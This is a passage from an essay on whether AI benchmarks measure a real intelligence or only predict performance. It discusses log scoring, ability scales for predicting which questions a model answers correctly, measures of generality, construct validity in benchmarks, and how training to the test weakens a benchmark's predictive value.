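Three results are too few to choose between the rankings. The observed results had a probability of 0.252 under the second ranking and 0.224 under the first, a ratio of only 1.125. If the same pattern repeated a hundred times, the ratio would be about 130,000, which would be overwhelming evidence for the second ranking.

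The log score is closely related to Dennett's idea. If we calculate it with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, it gives the number of bits needed to record the results using the forecasts. The results take 2.16 bits with the first ranking and 1.99 with the second, compared with 3 bits if every task is given a 50 per cent chance. So the ranking that forecasts better also gives a shorter description of the results, not counting the bits needed to describe the ranking itself.

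Yudkowsky and Soares explain the choice of logarithms in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to their book. Scoring a forecaster by the probability she gave to the right answer would be simpler, but it would reward exaggeration. If something has an 80 per cent chance of happening, an honest forecaster would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while one who claimed to be certain would score 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest forecaster, which leaves out the second term.) Logarithms remove this incentive. The honest forecaster averages about −0.50, while one who says 99 per cent averages about −0.93.

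Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other scoring rules also reward honesty, but they say that only logarithmic scoring gives a forecaster the same total score whether she answers one big question or several smaller ones. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky, and a 90 per cent chance of dry ground if the sky is blue, she gives "blue and dry" a 72 per cent chance, and ln 0.72 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.9.

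They conclude that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to score predictions. The claim is only roughly true because rules that reward honesty can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose a system succeeds at nine tasks out of ten. One forecaster gave it a 99 per cent chance on every task, and another gave it 70 per cent. The cautious forecaster wins on the log score, by −4.41 to −4.70, because the other was almost certain that the system would succeed at the task it failed. If we instead add up the squared errors, where lower is better, the confident forecaster wins by 0.98 to 1.30. But both rules reward a forecaster for getting the facts right, and neither lets her improve her expected score by lying.

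Goals differ from predictions because nothing in the world makes one goal correct. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that as minds get better at predicting, they tend to make the same predictions, since there is only one reality to predict. But two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war still want opposite results. Similarly, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice, who hates pineapple, and a success for Bob, who loves it. We can therefore score a ranking's forecasts without asking what anyone wants, but deciding which results are worth forecasting depends on what people want.

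### Predicting which questions an AI model will get right

A test average often predicts individual results poorly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that predicting from this average means giving easy and hard problems the same chance of being solved.

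They tried to do better by describing what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, covering logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science, among others. A question gets 0 on a scale if it doesn't need that ability, and the hardest questions get 5 or more. The AI model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those five people had settled on for a sample of the questions.

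Zhou and colleagues use a model's results to estimate its ability on each scale. Its ability is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, provided that the question demands no more than that level of anything else. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions used for that estimate. If testers added enough copies of the hardest ones, its average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a score on Epoch's index, this number doesn't depend on which other models take the test.

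We can use these profiles to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. We can make this prediction without weighting the scales or adding them up.

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible method. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict the model's success from the 18 question ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model they had further trained to predict success from the full text.

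The table gives the chance that each method assigns a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Question ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
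| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained language model, although training with them took four seconds instead of 300 hours for each model, not counting the work of rating the questions. The ratings did better on unfamiliar material, where the word summaries became useless. They also gave more trustworthy probabilities. On new benchmarks, their forecasts differed from the actual success rates by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the language model.

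The advantage was much smaller for some models. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the language model by 0.826 to 0.740 when predicting GPT-4o's performance, but by only 0.710 to 0.704 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their questions were too easy to show where o1 fails, which may well be true but needs testing with harder ones. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint, and the strongest models have improved greatly since then. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists a version published in Nature in April 2026.

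The study gives instrumentalists a good example. The random forest contains no number for a model's intelligence, or even for its ability in science. It learns only how success varies with the demands of the questions, which is enough to predict results on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. The study is less helpful to people who want a single ranking. An overall average might help someone choose between two models, but it gives every question the same probability of success, so it scores exactly 0.5 on this test.

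A realist could answer that the categories matter. People developed ideas such as "logical reasoning" and "social understanding" to explain one another's behaviour, and ratings based on these ideas carried over to new benchmarks better than the words of the questions did. That suggests the categories reflect something that different tasks share, though not that every category reflects the same thing.

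### Generality without intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a good system should handle many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that one underlying capacity explains success (realism). It argues that evaluators need only the first.

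They define a model's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which gives how often each task comes up. This definition doesn't include any hidden capacity, so they are right that someone can measure breadth of performance without believing in intelligence.

But someone has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 at these sports, and another scores 0.7 at all three.

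| Share of handball, badminton and polo in Q | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Either robot can win, or they can tie, depending on Q. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same form, but its weights depend on the length of a program instead of how often a task comes up. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but don't say what the sample should represent. A company can answer this by counting the requests its employees make. Q is then a fact about the company, and the average forecasts how useful a model will be there. The publisher of a general leaderboard has no such count for everyone who might read it.

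Their argument against realism is weaker. They present realism as the claim that a list of numbers describes a system's "athletic intelligence" and determines how well it plays each sport, and they say that no finite list could capture three such different games. But three numbers could, if each measured the robot's ability at one of the games. Realism is interesting only if a short list predicts results at many new games, and the example doesn't test that.

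Dhar and colleagues also notice that two systems with the same average score might fail at different tasks, one only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore propose a second measure of generality, based on how a system's success falls as tasks get harder. A system counts as more general if its successes lie within a narrower range of difficulty. If one system succeeds at every task up to difficulty 1 and no others, and another succeeds at every task up to difficulty 4, their formula makes the first eight times as general, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

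They also argue, correctly, that testing on more tasks makes an estimate more reliable, but their theorem exaggerates how much it helps to add questions to the same tasks. It implies that the error shrinks towards zero with enough questions, even though some of the error comes from which tasks the testers happened to draw. If a model's true scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing it on 25 random tasks leaves a standard error of at least 4 points, even with a million questions on each.

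The paper's evidence that intelligence tests fail to predict anything useful is a pair of graphs. One compares models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings from users' votes on LMArena, and shows that a model that does better at the puzzles isn't always more popular. The other shows that the models' performance also varies on three practical tests, such as picking names out of text. The main text gives no correlation coefficient for either graph, so it's hard to tell how weak the relationships are.

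A low correlation with LMArena would show only that ARC-AGI predicts votes poorly. Voters may prefer a friendly or nicely formatted answer from a model that is bad at unfamiliar puzzles. A low correlation for this pair would also be weak evidence about other tests, since Epoch compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73.

Dhar and colleagues anticipate the objection that intelligence is real. They answer that overlap between tasks could explain why scores correlate, as Thomson proposed for people, and that we shouldn't assume a general capacity if we can do without it. Doing without it is reasonable for an evaluator who only wants to predict performance on more tasks from the same Q. But an average over Q gives no reason to expect good results on a different kind of task. To predict those results, the evaluator needs some idea of what the old and new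 tasks have in common. Zhou and colleagues' scales provide this without assuming a single intelligence.

### How many benchmarks come with evidence?

If instrumentalists are right, a benchmark should come with evidence that its scores predict something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well developers justify their benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced tests of language models between 2018 and 2024, looking at construct validity, or how far a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure.

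About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were testing, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Just 31 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting, which is roughly the evidence an instrumentalist would want. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results, so readers usually couldn't tell whether one model's lead over another was more than luck.

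The review leaves out tests that AI companies released without publishing them at conferences, and it doesn't cover the newest benchmarks. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. These limitations are unlikely to change the main finding because the gaps the review found are large.

Bean and colleagues give an example of a test that predicts less than its name suggests. Students take the AIME math exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

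A common check is whether tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists several mathematics benchmarks whose scores should rise and fall together if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, meaning that the scores correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities. An instrumentalist can use both checks without accepting Borsboom's stricter requirement that the ability exist and cause the scores. But benchmarks that agree with one another can still poorly predict how well a model will help an engineer, so she would also need results from engineers.

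### Who decides what a ranking should predict?

An anti-realist can object that instrumentalism only moves the human choice from defining intelligence to deciding which results matter. A software company might want a ranking that predicts which model will fix the most bugs in its code, while a chatbot company might want one that predicts which model customers will like. The best ranking for one company could be the worst for the other, and no scoring rule can determine which result matters more.

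An instrumentalist can accept this, because people choose what to predict but not whether the prediction comes true. If both companies publish what they are trying to predict, anyone can check which ranking predicts it better. But she can no longer call either ranking the most predictive without saying what it predicts.

The objection is more serious when the predicted result is itself a judgement. Suppose supervisors give higher ratings to workers who speak as they do, and a hiring test also favours those people. The test could predict the ratings well without predicting the quality of the work well. A correlation with ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test and the ratings share a bias. To find it, someone would have to measure the work in another way, and would need a view about what good work is.

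### Does successful prediction need an explanation?

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. An intelligence realist can similarly say that IQ scores predict school results, income and health because they measure something real that helps people with all three.

Van Fraassen replied that the success of science is no more miraculous than the fact that mice run from cats. Mice that didn't run got eaten. Scientists likewise drop theories that predict badly, so those that remain are the successful ones. Tests are partly selected in the same way. Psychologists discard questions that don't correlate with the rest, and AI companies stop citing benchmarks that nobody finds informative.

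Selection explains why the tests still in use have a good record, but not why any one of them keeps predicting correctly. If a thousand people guess ten coin tosses, someone will probably get at least nine right. Selection explains that person's record, but we wouldn't expect them to do well on the next ten. IQ scores keep predicting results for people the test's designers never met, so their success must have some cause other than selection.

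A ranking could predict performance because of one general ability, separate abilities that help one another grow, or a good home that improves both test scores and later income. The need to explain the prediction is a reason to look for causes, but it supports intelligence realism only if one general ability explains the evidence better than the alternatives do.

### What happens when developers train for the test?

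A ranking that predicts performance well can stop doing so once people start to use it. Holding a lit match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Similarly, an AI developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on very similar questions, without improving it much at other tasks.

Suppose scores on a coding benchmark depend on real coding skill, with a variance of 1, and on chance, with a variance of 0.25. The scores then correlate with skill at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If some developers start preparing their models for this benchmark much more than others, that might add a variance of 3 unrelated to skill. The correlation would then drop to 1/√4.25, or about 0.49, even if no model's skill had changed.

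Bean and colleagues think this can happen even when developers act in good faith. If many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they will keep the methods that happen to work on it, and these may not work as well elsewhere. They discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower when researchers gave them similar new questions, probably because some had been trained on the originals or close copies.

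An instrumentalist can respond by continuing to check whether a ranking predicts performance. Testers can hold back some questions, write new ones and compare a ranking's old forecasts with later results. They can also prepare all the models equally, as Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues did. If a benchmark stops predicting anything, people should stop using it, whatever it once measured. This works, but only after some forecasts have failed. A tester who knows why a score used to predict coding skill can see in advance which kinds of training will stop it from predicting that skill.

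### When the cause makes a difference

Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well, because older children have bigger feet and have spent more time at school. A teacher who only wants to guess which of two children reads better could use shoe size, but giving them bigger shoes would not improve their reading.

Theories that explain intelligence as a general ability, as Thomson's overlapping processes or as mutualism can all account for the same test scores, but they make different predictions about how learning more words affects a child's other abilities. A psychologist therefore can't choose between them by looking only at how well they fit existing scores.

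AI developers need to know why scores in different subjects rise together before they decide what training data to buy. Suppose existing models that score ten points higher in mathematics usually score ten points higher in law as well. Burnham's "deep" theory (a single ability) and his "contingent" theory (separate spending on each skill) would predict an ordinary new model's law score equally well. But if a developer spends all its money on mathematics and gains ten points there, the deep theory predicts a gain of about ten points in law, while the contingent theory predicts almost none.

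An instrumentalist can reply that these are predictions too. She can score a theory on how well it predicts the effects of a change, as well as on its predictions about systems that no one has changed. This is a good reply, but it requires her to consider causes, which the simple version of her view allowed her to ignore. She can stay neutral only between theories that predict the same result for every experiment anyone could do.

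Which theories those are depends on what people can test. No one can find out whether John's 70 per cent chance of a right answer describes John himself or only the people at his level, because he would remember the question if he were asked it again. A tester can easily find this out for a language model by asking it the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and counting how often it answers correctly.
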